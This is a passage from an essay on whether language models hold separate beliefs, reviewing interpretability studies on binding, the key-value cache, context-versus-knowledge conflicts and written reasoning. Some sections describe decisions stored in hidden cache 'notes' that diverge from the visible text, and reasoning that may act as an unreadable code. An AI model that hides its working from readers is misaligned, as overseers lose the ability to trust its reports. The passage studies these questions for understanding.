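Matching tags turn out to be only part of how models retrieve a fact. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In their example, a prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. A second prompt says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. They copied the activations at the last token of the second prompt into the first, just before the layer where the model retrieves its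 answer. The new answer shows what the copied activations contained:

- "Jam" means that they contained a position. Ann is second in the second prompt, and the second person in the first prompt loves jam.
- "Ale" means that they contained the name Ann, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the lexical mechanism.
- "Pie" means that they contained a pointer to the answer itself, which they call the reflexive mechanism.

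All three contributed. In lists of 20 facts, position largely determined the answer near the beginning and end, but it accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers in the middle. Many of the others were items close to the indicated position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues modelled the score of item i as

Y_i = w_pos N(i | i_P, σ²) + w_lex [i = i_L] + w_ref [i = i_R],

where i_P, i_L and i_R are the items that the three mechanisms indicate, the w's are weights, and each bracket equals one if the statement in it is true and zero otherwise. N is a bell curve that is wider for positions in the middle of the list. For one 2-billion-parameter model, the formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual distribution of answers, where 1 is perfect. Position alone scored 0.44, which is worse than treating every item as equally likely.

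The mixture also depends on the question. Suppose the model has read "Ann loves pie". When the answer comes later in the sentence than the word given in the question, as in "What does Ann love?", the model relies more on the name. When the answer comes earlier, as in "Who loves pie?", it relies more on the pointer, because attention only runs backwards and the vector at "Ann" can't contain "pie". Elhelo and colleagues found that models use different parts of their weights for different forms of a question. Here, the model uses different routes for different questions about the same sentence, but those routes can still lead to the same stored items.

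These results leave open whether the pairs are causally separable. The model answers a question about Greg mainly from the pair for Greg and makes little use of the pair for Laura, but Laura's job could never have answered that question. The binding experiments don't include a case like Clouseau's, in which either of two facts could have led to the same conclusion.

### More facts and changing facts

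A model confuses more bindings as their number grows. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models lists that assigned a task to each person, then asked about one person. They measured capacity as the number of assignments at which accuracy fell below the midpoint between chance and the model's accuracy with one assignment. Among 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters, capacity ranged from 3 to at least 24, the longest list in that test. The median was 3 for models built with older training methods and 16 for more modern ones. In a finer test of models with up to 3 billion parameters, capacity grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.82, so doubling a model's size raised capacity by about 77 per cent. These models are much smaller than the leading ones of 2026, whose limits may be far higher.

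Unrelated text lowered accuracy. With eight assignments, eight models answered between 27 and 96 per cent of questions correctly. After 256 tokens of filler, they answered between 10 and 31 per cent correctly.

Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that such failures don't show that the model has lost the fact. If s is the probability that the activations still hold it, a the probability that the model can then reach it, and b the accuracy of guessing, accuracy is

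p = b + (1 − b)sa.

The same p can come from a low s or a low a. Similarly, a person who can't recall where the keys are may have forgotten their location, or may remember it as soon as someone mentions the refrigerator.

Facts can also change partway through a text. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used stories in which someone puts objects into numbered boxes, moves them and takes them out, ending with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". From a 13-billion-parameter model's activations at the last token, they could decode whether an object was in that box with nearly 90 per cent accuracy. When they tried to decode which box each mentioned object was in, accuracy never reached 30 per cent, with chance at about 12 per cent. The model apparently gathered what it needed once it reached the final phrase, rather than keeping a running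 inventory in those activations. This is evidence against the idea that a model blends its whole context into one overall state, at least in stories like these.

After reading "Remove the jar from Box 2", the model uses a tag that suppresses "jar" as an answer in general, rather than only undoing the link between the jar and that box. The model could therefore also fail to report a jar in another box, which would be a failure of functional discreteness. Tang and colleagues used this finding to predict errors that existing tests had missed, and confirmed them. Cancelling the tag fixed some of the errors.

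The details also vary between models. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found a small set of attention heads that carry updated bindings and use them when a question names the entity. In Gemma models, this information is in both the queries and the keys of these heads, while in Llama models it is mainly in the keys. The models at least share a way of binding, whereas Ramsey and colleagues complained that networks storing the same proposition have nothing in common that psychology could use.

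### Negation, quantifiers and conditionals

Nearly all the sentences in these experiments give a person or object a single property or place. Even the short stories were rewritten lists of such facts. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their passages are synthetic and may not reflect the variety of human writing.

Matching tags show that two items are related, but not how they are related. "Greg is not a nurse" also connects Greg with nursing, and the decoder cannot express the denial. It infers the relation from the type of word, so any occupation it pairs with Greg becomes WorksAs(Greg, …), even if the text says that he married a nurse. "Every nurse lives in Peru" contains no individual to tag. "If the hotel is closed, the butler is lying" does not assert either clause, so a tag joining "butler" to "lying" would leave out the condition.

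Some sentences don't fit in a grid of people and properties, such as the conditional "The train will be late if there is snow in the mountains." Models can often answer questions about such sentences, so their activations must carry the relevant information in some form. Each sentence might have a separate state, or the information might be spread over many tokens and combined only when a question requires it. Which of these happens matters for the study of beliefs, because many beliefs have this more complex form.

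## Is the information carried by the words or by the key-value cache?

Philosophers call what carries a content its vehicle, as ink is the vehicle of a written sentence. According to the text-store proposal, the vehicle of the information that the hotel is closed is a sentence in the context, which anyone can read or delete. But when a transformer answers a question about the butler, it uses the keys and values in its cache, which it computed from that sentence and the text around it, rather than the letters themselves. If those vectors are the vehicles, the fact that the sentences are separate is weak evidence that the system has separate beliefs.

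### Recomputing a cache from three tokens

The case for the words is that they determine the vectors in the cache. A toy two-layer transformer shows how. It represents each token by a single number: 6 for "hotel", 0 for "is" and 3 for "closed". It has no feed-forward networks, and it needs no keys because it attends equally to every available token. Each layer uses the tokens' numbers as values, then adds to each number the average of the values up to that point.

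1. The program stores the layer 1 values, which are 6, 0 and 3.
2. "Hotel" can attend only to itself, so layer 1 turns its number into 6 + 6 = 12. "Is" becomes 0 + (6 + 0)/2 = 3, and "closed" becomes 3 + (6 + 0 + 3)/3 = 6.
3. The program stores these results as the layer 2 values, which are 12, 3 and 6.

If the program deletes these six numbers and reads the three words again with the same weights, it gets the same numbers. Adding "today" at the end changes none of them, because a token can't attend to later ones. In *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, Pakniyat (2026) proves that both results hold for full-sized transformers, so the next output is the same whether the program uses the cache or rereads everything.

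Changing the first word to "shop", with the number 12, has a wider effect:

| | First word | "is" | "closed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hotel is closed", layer 1 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| "Hotel is closed", layer 2 | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| "Shop is closed", layer 1 | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| "Shop is closed", layer 2 | 24 | 6 | 8 |

The word "closed" has the same layer 1 value in both sentences, but its layer 2 value differs because layer 1 mixed in some of the first word. In a real model this mixing happens at every layer, so a sentence's cache entries depend on the text before it. Ramsey and colleagues made a similar complaint about Networks A and B, which store "Dogs have fur" in different weights. But a language model derives every version of a sentence from the same words, using the same weights.

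*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* found that models produced identical output when they reprocessed the whole text at every step instead of using the key-value cache. The test covered six models with up to 4 billion parameters, each generating 30 tokens. Reprocessing took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long as using the cache.

It is also possible to recover the words from the vectors. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that two different prompts almost certainly give different vectors at the last token. The distance between the two vectors is a very smooth function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that randomly chosen starting weights have zero probability of landing in, and training doesn't move the weights there. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts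 with the same vector. Their program recovers a prompt from the vectors at all its positions by trying vocabulary items at each position in turn until the vectors match.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof to the model's output probabilities, and notes that the proof assumes exact numbers while real computers round them. Rounding aside, anyone with the weights can compute the cache from the text and recover the text from the cache. Since both contain the information, we can't use that to decide which is the vehicle.

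### Determining a state and doing its work

The text may determine the contents of the key-value cache while the cache produces the answer. Similarly, the walls of a house hold up the roof, although an architect's plan determines where they go and a builder could use it to replace one that fell down.

In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, experimenters asked a small model "What language is spoken in France?" and replaced its vectors at one layer with those from "What is the capital of Australia?" The model answered "Canberra", whichever layer they chose. The design of a transformer more or less guarantees this result, since everything after a layer depends on that layer's vectors, but the experiment makes clear that words affect the answer only through vectors.

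The sentence in the text is still an earlier cause of the answer, but that isn't enough to make it a belief. A railway timetable can also be an earlier cause of Clouseau's conclusion, and we wouldn't call the timetable one of his beliefs. The case for the text as a belief store is stronger if each sentence has its own vectors, so that separate items in the text correspond to separate items in the cache. Researchers can test this by changing some cache entries while leaving the words unchanged.

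### Conclusions stored while reading

Li (2026) reports the most detailed experiments of this kind in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*. In the main example, a model acts as a customer-support agent for a shop. Its prompt of about 958 tokens lists the customer's account role as "verified_admin". Under a later rule, the agent should carry out requests from a verified admin but must pass any request from a suspended user to another team. After thirty more rules and a refund request, the model must choose its next action.

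Li then changed the role to "suspended_user" and compared four versions of the cache:

- The stale version kept every entry from the old prompt.
- The field-only version had new entries for the two tokens that give the role, and old entries everywhere else.
- The full-downstream version had new entries for the role and everything after it.
- The oracle version came from reading the whole new prompt from scratch.

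A recovery score of 0 means the model made the same decision as with the stale cache, and 1 means it made the same decision as with the oracle. The full-downstream version scored 1.0. The field-only version scored −0.028 on Llama-3.1-8B and close to zero on most other models, so replacing only the entries for the role had almost no effect on a decision that depended on the role. The highest field-only score across the four model families tested (Qwen3, Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Mistral) was 0.137, for Mistral-7B.

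The toy transformer shows part of the reason. Writing 12 and 24 under the first word leaves the old 3 and 6 in layer 2 under the other two words, where the new text would give 6 and 8. According to Li, the model also works out what to do while reading the prompt and stores this conclusion in the vectors of later tokens, mainly punctuation, line breaks and the instructions near the end. Its decision then depends on those vectors, which Li calls notes.

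Several controls support this explanation. In one, Li kept the customer's role the same and changed one word in the rule, which reversed the right decision. Copying the entries after that word from one prompt to the other carried over the whole reversal, with recovery between 0.998 and 1.009 in three models. Copying the entries for the changed word itself had no effect. The later entries therefore contained more than a copy of the role. A linear classifier could also read the decision itself from a delimiter's vectors, which suggests that the entries didn't just contain separate copies of the role and the rule. The decision was readable there about a third of the way through the layers, whereas the answer at the last token didn't settle until about three-quarters of the way through.

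The notes were also fairly localised in the Qwen3 and Llama models, where the eight most influential later positions recovered 0.74 to 0.79 of the decision, while eight random ones recovered at most 0.035. In the Gemma and Mistral models, eight random positions recovered about half, so the conclusion was more spread out.

In one test, Li kept the role and its cache entries but replaced the later entries with ones from a prompt that led to the opposite decision. The models followed the replacement entries, with recovery of about 1.0. The text still supported the original decision, so someone reading it would have misjudged what the models were acting on.

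The effect has limits. When the question asked for an attribute stated in the prompt, that attribute's own cache entries accounted for 0.25 to 0.63 of the answer. This helps explain why Feng and Steinhardt, in their work on binding vectors, could change the answer about where someone lives by replacing the activations at the country. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model also relied more on the original fact. In a test with stored information about a user, changing only the fact's entries recovered 0.55 of the decision. When Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning first, a small change that had failed every time without it succeeded every time, apparently because the model attended to the role again while writing.

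Li could also correct the decision by adding a line to the end of the text to say that the role had changed and that this overrode any earlier value. In tests on Qwen3-8B, this always worked and didn't affect other conversations. Li compared it with ROME, the weight-editing method described earlier, in a similar task about cancelling an order that had already shipped. ROME corrected the decision about that order, but the model then wrongly refused to cancel eight other orders that hadn't shipped, and five of ten unrelated decisions changed. So adding text can change what a system does far more selectively than editing weights, even if the model doesn't work directly from the text.

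### Intermediate results in rows of dots

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put uninformative filler, such as a row of dots, between a question and its answer. They told two very large models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, to answer without explaining. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54 to about 72 per cent on questions that add a number to a fact, such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" It raised accuracy from 31 to 61 per cent on systems of equations, and from 21 to 24 per cent on sums of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of two elements. Counting sequences and the alphabet helped about as much as dots.

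Brauer and colleagues tested whether the dots' vectors contributed to the answers by pairing questions that differed in one value. They ran DeepSeek V3 on both questions, then copied the cache entries at the dots from one (the donor) into the other (the target), leaving the rest of the target's prompt unchanged. They then checked where the donor's answer ranked by probability among all possible next tokens.

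| Task | What differed | Pairs | Rank of the donor's answer | Targets that gave the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact plus a number | The fact | 500 | From 96 to 11 | 13% |
| System of equations | An intermediate value | 409 | From 236 to 15 | 6.4% |
| Sum of two facts | The first fact | 405 | From 88 to 18 | 7.4% |
| Sum of two facts | The second fact | 436 | Up 58 places from 90 | 2.8% |

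If the words at each position carried the information there, replacing a row of dots with an identical row would change nothing. The effect of the swap doesn't refute the claim that the words determine the cache, because the text of the question still determines the vectors at the dots. But it means one can't learn what the model has stored at a position by reading the word there.

The transplants usually moved the answer only part of the way toward the donor's. In the equations task, they changed 34.7 per cent of answers, mostly to something other than the donor's answer. The model could still attend to the target question, so the dots were probably one of several sources of information for its answer.

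The dots also offer some support for separate states inside the cache. In the sums of two facts, the first number could be decoded from 12 of the 53 filler positions. Transplanting only those 12 positions raised the donor's answer by 65 places, while transplanting the whole row raised it by 70 and transplanting the other 41 positions raised it by 12. For the second number, 16 positions accounted for 49 of the whole row's 58 places. Some positions may belong to both groups, but the model didn't spread either number evenly over the row.

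The dots' vectors are harder to interpret than sentences, but interpreting them is possible. Brauer and colleagues translated the vectors into lists of likely words and numbers and gave the lists to other language models. For questions the original model had answered correctly, the best of these models identified the intermediate values 82 to 94 per cent of the time. All the tasks had intermediate values that were easy to name, such as a number or a city.

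### Does the cache hold more information than the text?

Kuang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *KV-PRM*, argue that the cache holds far more information per position than text does. They assume that each vector of length d is a sum of d independent directions of meaning, and that each direction is present positively, present negatively or absent. A position then has 3^d possible states, and L positions have 3^(dL). A text of m tokens from a vocabulary of size V can take V^m forms. To give every state its own text, we need

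V^m ≥ 3^(dL), so m ≥ dL × log 3 / log V.

For vectors of length 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000, this comes to about 383 tokens of text for each position in the cache.

Counting every state the vectors could be in overstates how much information the cache carries, because the text limits which states they reach. With fixed weights, each text produces one cache, so texts of L tokens from a vocabulary of size V can produce at most V^L different caches. The cache therefore can't carry more information than the text.

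In their proof, Kuang and colleagues treat the text as decoded from the cache, with some detail lost. This is partly right, since a model that writes "Tuesday" may have given "Wednesday" almost the same probability, and the written word doesn't show that. But anyone with the weights can recompute the probabilities from the preceding text.

The cache contains results that the text doesn't state. If a question mentions tungsten, the vectors may come to carry its atomic number, which the model supplies from its weights. The text and the weights together still determine everything in the cache, but reusing it avoids repeating the computation. Kuang and colleagues trained a model to judge reasoning from the cache. It generally did at least as well as one that reread the text, with up to 5,000 times less computation per judgment.

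How much information can be extracted from the cache also depends on the method. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Speedup*, averaged the cache vectors of an 8-billion-parameter model and used the result to classify texts. The averages scored between 0.35 and 0.63 on four tasks, while a model built for the purpose scored between 0.71 and 0.95. Averaging discards a lot of information, so these scores are a poor measure of how much the cache contains. Even an accurate measure would not show whether the cache holds separate beliefs or a single tangled state.

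### Two ways to delete a fact

Suppose a model has read that the hotel is closed and then read the butler's story, and a programmer wants it to lose the fact about the hotel.

She can delete the sentence from the text and recompute the cache. Every later token then gets new entries, and the model ends up exactly as if nobody had mentioned the hotel. If it had concluded from that sentence that the butler was lying, that conclusion disappears too, unless other evidence supports it. This removes the fact from the whole system, but only by rebuilding everything that came after it, so it doesn't show that the fact had a separate state in the old cache.

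She can instead delete only the cache entries at the sentence's own tokens. Li replaced entries rather than deleting them, but the results suggest that a conclusion stored at later tokens would survive. The model might go on treating the butler as a liar after losing the sentence that gave it reason to do so. This would be a fault in a database, but people often forget their evidence and keep the conclusion. In that respect, the second deletion is closer to Henry's forgetting about his keys, which left his other beliefs in place.

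However, the later entries may also contain traces of the fact itself, in which case the model hasn't forgotten it. Deleting entries can also do wider damage. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* tested two small models with five standard methods of discarding entries that seem less important. Even with three-quarters of the cache left, at most 28 per cent of the output tokens matched the original output. That measure is harsh, because one different token can change all the tokens after it, but the result suggests that cache entries are harder to remove without side effects than sentences are.

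Adding a fact to the cache on its own works better. Li computed a passage's cache entries in isolation, adjusted the keys for the passage's new position, and inserted the entries into another prompt's cache. On 1,540 questions about long conversations, three Qwen3 models were about as accurate with the inserted entries as after reading everything in order. The same words get different vectors in different contexts, but the differences often have little effect on the answer.

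The exceptions are facts that refer to one another. In one test, one line specified which setting governed a request, and another gave that setting's value. When Li computed the two lines together, Llama-3.1-8B made the same decision as with a fully recomputed cache 76 per cent of the time. When Li computed them in separate blocks, agreement fell to 46 per cent. In a test on another model, splitting two independent facts lowered agreement by only 4 percentage points. By the same logic, Clouseau's facts about the hotel and the train could go into separate blocks, but separating "The butler stayed at the Bellevue" from "The Bellevue is closed" would be risky.

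### Many patterns at once

Ramsey and colleagues object to activation patterns because a network has only one at a time. This objection doesn't apply to the key-value cache, which holds vectors for every token at every layer and keeps them as new tokens arrive. The vectors for the hotel sentence remain in the cache while the model discusses the weather, and the model can use them again when somebody mentions the butler.

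These patterns don't match propositions one to one, though. A sentence's vectors are spread over several tokens and many layers, and a conclusion drawn from the sentence may be stored at a full stop several lines later. The vectors also last only as long as the program keeps the cache. A program can delete the cache when a conversation ends and rebuild it later if it has kept the text. The model uses the vectors while it is answering, but the text is much better suited to keeping information for years.

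## When does a model accept what its context says?

A system can store a sentence, as text or as vectors, without believing it. To catch the butler lying, Clouseau has to take in both "I spent the evening at the village hotel" and "The hotel is closed for the season", but he believes only the second. In a language model's context, the two sentences are equally separate and equally readable, so their presence there doesn't determine which one the model believes.

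A belief consists of a content and an attitude towards it. Chalmers points out that the same proposition can be the object of a belief, a goal, a supposition or a credence (a degree of confidence), and that these attitudes lead to very different behaviour. A system that represents an earthquake might believe one has happened or be trying to cause one.

Philosophers who think of beliefs as inner sentences often use the metaphor of a "belief box". To believe that the hotel is closed is to have a sentence with that meaning in the belief box, and to want it to be closed is to have the same sentence in the desire box. A sentence can be in the belief box without being stored in a particular place, as long as the system uses it as people use their beliefs, as a premise for working out what is true and what to do.

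It isn't clear what makes a language model accept some sentences in its context as premises. A programmer could put "It is true that" before those sentences, but a character quoted in the context could use the same words. The label is more text, which the model may or may not accept. So something other than the text must determine which sentences the model treats as premises, and the obvious candidate is its weights.

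### Text that contradicts the weights

When a text contradicts what a model learned in training, the model's answer shows which of the two it relied on. Early results seemed to conflict. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) recounts that models ignored the text about 47 per cent of the time in a 2021 study but followed it about 96 per cent of the time in a 2024 study. Jeripity Venkata thinks the quality of the text explains the gap. The 2021 researchers only swapped a name in each passage, so the rest still fitted the original name, while the 2024 researchers used fluent passages that supported the false claim.

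Jeripity Venkata then tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. Each prompt included one sentence with a wrong answer. In some runs the model had already given its own answer earlier in the conversation. A further test on 100 of these questions added an instruction to use the model's own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence. Subjects are classed as obscure or well known based on their Wikipedia page views.

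| Model | Sentence alone, obscure | Sentence alone, well known | After own answer, obscure | After own answer, well known | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

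When the instruction was to use only the document, all five models followed it essentially every time.

The high figures for the sentence alone are weak evidence that the models accepted it. Someone who had come to believe that a certain person directed a film would count that as part of their own knowledge, but GPT-5.5 nearly always dropped the claim when told to use its own knowledge. It may have treated the original question as a question about the text. The comparison isn't decisive, though, because the warning about errors also gave GPT-5.5 a reason to doubt the claim. The models also answered only 40 to 62 per cent of the questions correctly without a document, so in many cases they had no correct answer to replace.

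A claim's plausibility also affects whether a model accepts it. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) identified answers that a model gave consistently, then prepared passages that agreed with them, contradicted them plausibly or contradicted them absurdly. For example, if the model answered that a boulder made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible alternative was the planet's gravity and an absurd one was a dance party. When told to answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 kept its original answer 89.2 per cent of the time after an agreeing passage, 71.8 per cent after an absurd one and 33.7 per cent after a plausible one. But the plausible passages came from datasets of questions with more than one acceptable answer, so a change of answer wasn't always a mistake.

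The weights also affected results on tasks that should have depended only on the supplied text. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to rely only on the passage, its accuracy was about 31 percentage points lower with absurd passages than with passages that agreed with what it had learned in training. In another test, GPT-4o had to check whether an answer matched a reference answer. It marked a matching answer as incorrect because the answer also repeated the source passage's recommendation of motor oil for toothache.

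Small changes of wording can matter even more. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open models of up to 32 billion parameters claims such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Larger models were generally more likely to give the answer they had learned. But rephrasing the question alone changed how often a model did so by up to 95 percentage points. The largest change came from replacing a plain question with the unfinished sentence "Of course, the capital of Poland is". In one Pythia model, inserting an unrelated paragraph about plant cells raised the share of answers that followed the false claim from 29 to 93 per cent, but such filler lowered it in several other models. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between memory and context is not a stable property of a model.

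The kind of fact also matters, although the evidence is mixed. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were hardest to persuade about facts that change over time or are in dispute, and that these traits predicted resistance better than a fact's popularity did. Jeripity Venkata, whose questions were mostly about stable facts, found that popularity predicted resistance but a rough measure of changeability did not.

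A model can also process a claim accurately without accepting it. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) reports that when models turned structured data into prose, a judge model rated the prose only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale when the data was counterfactual than when it was true. The gap was three to four times larger with a second judge model, which is still small. A model's accurate use of a sentence is therefore poor evidence that the sentence is in its belief box.

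### A switch between context and weights

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked inside models for what determines whether they follow the context or their prior knowledge. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a task that pairs a false text, such as "The capital of France is London", with an instruction either to follow the text or to ignore it. They counted a case as correct only if the model answered "London" when told to follow the text and "Paris" when told to ignore it.

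They then took pairs of runs that differed only in the instruction and copied the attention outputs at the last token from one run to the other. Copying the outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer, but the model didn't assign "London" a high probability until after layer 24. The middle layers therefore seem to determine which source to use, and later layers retrieve the answer from it.

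At layer 16, Minder and colleagues searched for a single direction that carried this choice. Let h be the model's vector at the last token, u a vector of length one in that direction, and I the matrix that leaves vectors unchanged. They replaced h with

h̃ = (I − uuᵀ)h + cu.

The first term removes the part of h along u, and the second adds a fixed amount c in that direction. They used c = 6 to make the model rely on the context and c = −6 to make it rely on the weights. If u were the first axis of a two-dimensional space, setting c to 6 would turn (−4, 3) into (6, 3).

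With no instruction in the prompt, setting c in this way produced the right pair of answers 83 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for written instructions. The same direction worked 73 per cent of the time in the ordinary assistant version of the model, which had not had the special fine-tuning, and written instructions did much worse in that version. In the base model, which has no assistant training, the direction never worked without examples in the prompt but worked very well with ten. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in a Gemma model and a Mistral model.

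This is the closest thing yet found to a mechanism for the belief box, but it seems to apply to the context as a whole. To catch the butler, a model has to rely on the sentence about the closed hotel and reject the alibi next to it. The experiments didn't test such a choice, and increasing reliance on context would presumably make the model more likely to accept both sentences. The method also worked best when the model could copy the answer from the text, whereas beliefs have to serve as premises for reasoning.

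### Tracking what a character believes

A model that doubts the butler also has to keep his claims separate from what is true. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies a closely related ability, keeping track of what the characters in a story believe. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. When the model is asked what Bob believes the cup contains, the right answer is "coffee" if he can see what Carla does and "unknown" if he can't. The researchers worked mainly with Llama-3-70B, using 80 cases per experiment that the model already answered correctly.

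The model appears to give each character, object and drink a tag that marks its order of appearance, much like the tags in the binding experiments. When a question names Carla and the cup, the model retrieves the tag of the matching drink, then uses that tag to retrieve the drink. Prakash and colleagues call these steps lookbacks.

To test this, they wrote a second story with the characters in reverse order and new drinks. Its correct answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They then copied the vector at the last token of this story into the original story, where the correct answer was "coffee". When they copied it after layer 56, the model output "tea". When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model output "beer", which was wrong for both stories but was the first drink in the original. At those layers, the vector evidently carried something like "the first drink", and not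 yet the drink's name.

A third lookback deals with what characters can see. Prakash and colleagues copied the vectors at the visibility sentence, in layers 10 to 23, from a story where Bob could see Carla into one where he couldn't. The model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. They couldn't establish exactly what information this lookback retrieves, partly because their stories had only two characters.

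In these stories, the model infers what Bob believes about the cup from what happened and what he could see. A list of the sentences in its context would not include this belief, because no sentence states it. But the model's success in tracking Bob's belief doesn't show what the model itself accepts.

### One router for belief, fiction and supposition

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completed either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". They searched for small sets of directions in the model's activations that would change its answer when copied from one run to another.

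They found two kinds of mechanism. The first, which they call the value slot, is at the colour word and holds the colour. Directions they trained to change the answer about Anna's belief were 87 to 95 per cent as effective at changing the answer about reality, across three model families. So the slot holds "blue" but not whether blue is a belief or a fact.

The second, which they call a router, is at the end of the question and selects the colour the model gives. To test it, Steele and colleagues copied its directions from a prompt about a different object in a third colour. The answer switched between the believed colour and the real one every time, never to the third. Removing the router for beliefs from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model cut its accuracy about Anna's belief from 95.6 per cent to zero, while removing random directions had almost no effect. However, in one model a simple classifier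 could tell perfectly from the colour word alone whether the colour was believed or real. That model therefore records the attitude in the same place as the content, even though the value slot doesn't carry it.

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) extends the idea to paintings, memories and hypothetical cases. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier called such contexts "mental spaces" and argued that language builds them all in the same way. Steele and colleagues trained a set of directions on one kind of context, such as "If things were different, the cup would be blue", and applied it unchanged to the others. They measured the result as

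transfer = (rate on other kinds − random rate) / (rate on its own kind − random rate),

where each rate is how often the answer changed as intended, and the random rate comes from randomly chosen directions. A score of 1 would mean that the directions worked as well on the other kinds as on their own. Three models with about 3 billion parameters scored 0.73, 0.89 and 0.71. Reports of belief were no more distinct from hypothetical cases than from other contexts.

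Models were bad at distinguishing a possible belief from an actual one. When told that Alice might believe the cup is blue but in fact believes it is red, models asked about the possible belief assigned "red" between 40 and 96 per cent of the probability.

Another result makes it harder to call the stored values beliefs, because we ordinarily expect a single belief to guide both what people say and what they infer. Steele and colleagues gave a model a rule that sent blue and green things to Anna, and red and brown things to Ben. In one 3-billion-parameter model, one set of directions changed every report of an object's colour but none of the conclusions about who should get it. A second set changed every conclusion but only 32 per cent of the reports. The test used only one rule, and the separation was much less clean in a second model, where the first set also changed 49 per cent of the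 conclusions.

All these prompts are short and artificial. The experiments also treat whatever follows the words "In reality" as real, although a false claim can follow those words too. The router separates what a text presents as real from what it presents as believed or imagined, while Minder and colleagues' direction affects whether the model relies on the text. Accepting a sentence seems to require both, but none of these experiments tests how the two are connected.

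### Separate contents and a shared attitude

If the weights determine what a model accepts, the contents of a text store may be modular even though the model's attitude to them is not. A programmer can add the sentence about the hotel without changing any others, but whether the model treats it as true depends on the instructions, the wording of the question and how well the claim fits everything the model learned in training. Training can also change the model's attitude to many sentences at once. Sutradhar and Roger, for example, taught a model to treat false facts inside a special tag much as it treated true ones.

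Different beliefs can share a mechanism. The belief box holds many sentences, and a semantic network can use the same search procedure for all its nodes. The difficulty is that a sentence can stop working as a belief while the store is unchanged. If rephrasing a question is enough to make a model ignore a sentence, the model hasn't lost a belief in the way Henry lost his belief about the keys.

One reply is that what people accept also depends on diffuse background knowledge. According to research on learning cited by Sun and colleagues, people judge a new idea partly by whether it is coherent and plausible given what they already think. When Clouseau accepts that the hotel is closed, he relies on what he knows about tourist seasons, locked doors and which villagers to trust, and he could never list everything that played a part. We still count the result as a separate belief. On this view,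 background knowledge controls which sentences enter the box, and propositional modularity concerns only the sentences already in it.

This reply is more convincing about how beliefs form than about how they last. Once Clouseau accepts that the hotel is closed, he normally keeps believing it however someone phrases the next question. In the conflict experiments, whether a model accepted what its context said could change from one question to the next.

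Those experiments are a severe test because they use claims that may conflict with something the model has learned. Most sentences in a text store are about local matters, such as where the keys are, and the weights contain nothing about these. The results for obscure subjects suggest that models usually accept such sentences. But the butler's alibi is also about a local matter, and to reject it, a model needs the other sentences in its context and whatever it has learned about suspects.

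## Does written reasoning produce the answer through what it says?

A reasoning model writes much of its context itself, sometimes hundreds of sentences before it answers. Suppose that such a model considers the butler's story, writes "The hotel is closed for the season, so he can't have stayed there", and then answers that he is lying. That sentence could be related to the answer in three ways:

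- It could be a premise. The model reaches its verdict because the sentence states that the hotel is closed.
- It could be a code. Perhaps the model learned in training to write about hotels when a suspect seems guilty, and then to treat any mention of a hotel as a sign of guilt.
- It could be a commentary. The model had settled on its verdict while reading the story, and would have given it whatever it wrote in between.

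The text-store proposal requires written sentences to act as premises, which affect the answer through their ordinary meaning. Sentences that act as a code also affect the answer, but anyone who read them as English would misunderstand them. Sentences that serve only as commentary can be read as English but don't help produce the answer.

### State over Tokens

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, argue that we shouldn't read a model's written reasoning as an explanation of how it reached its answer. They describe it instead as the state of a computation, meaning the information that one step passes to the next. If S₀ is the user's input and M is the model, then

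S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k),

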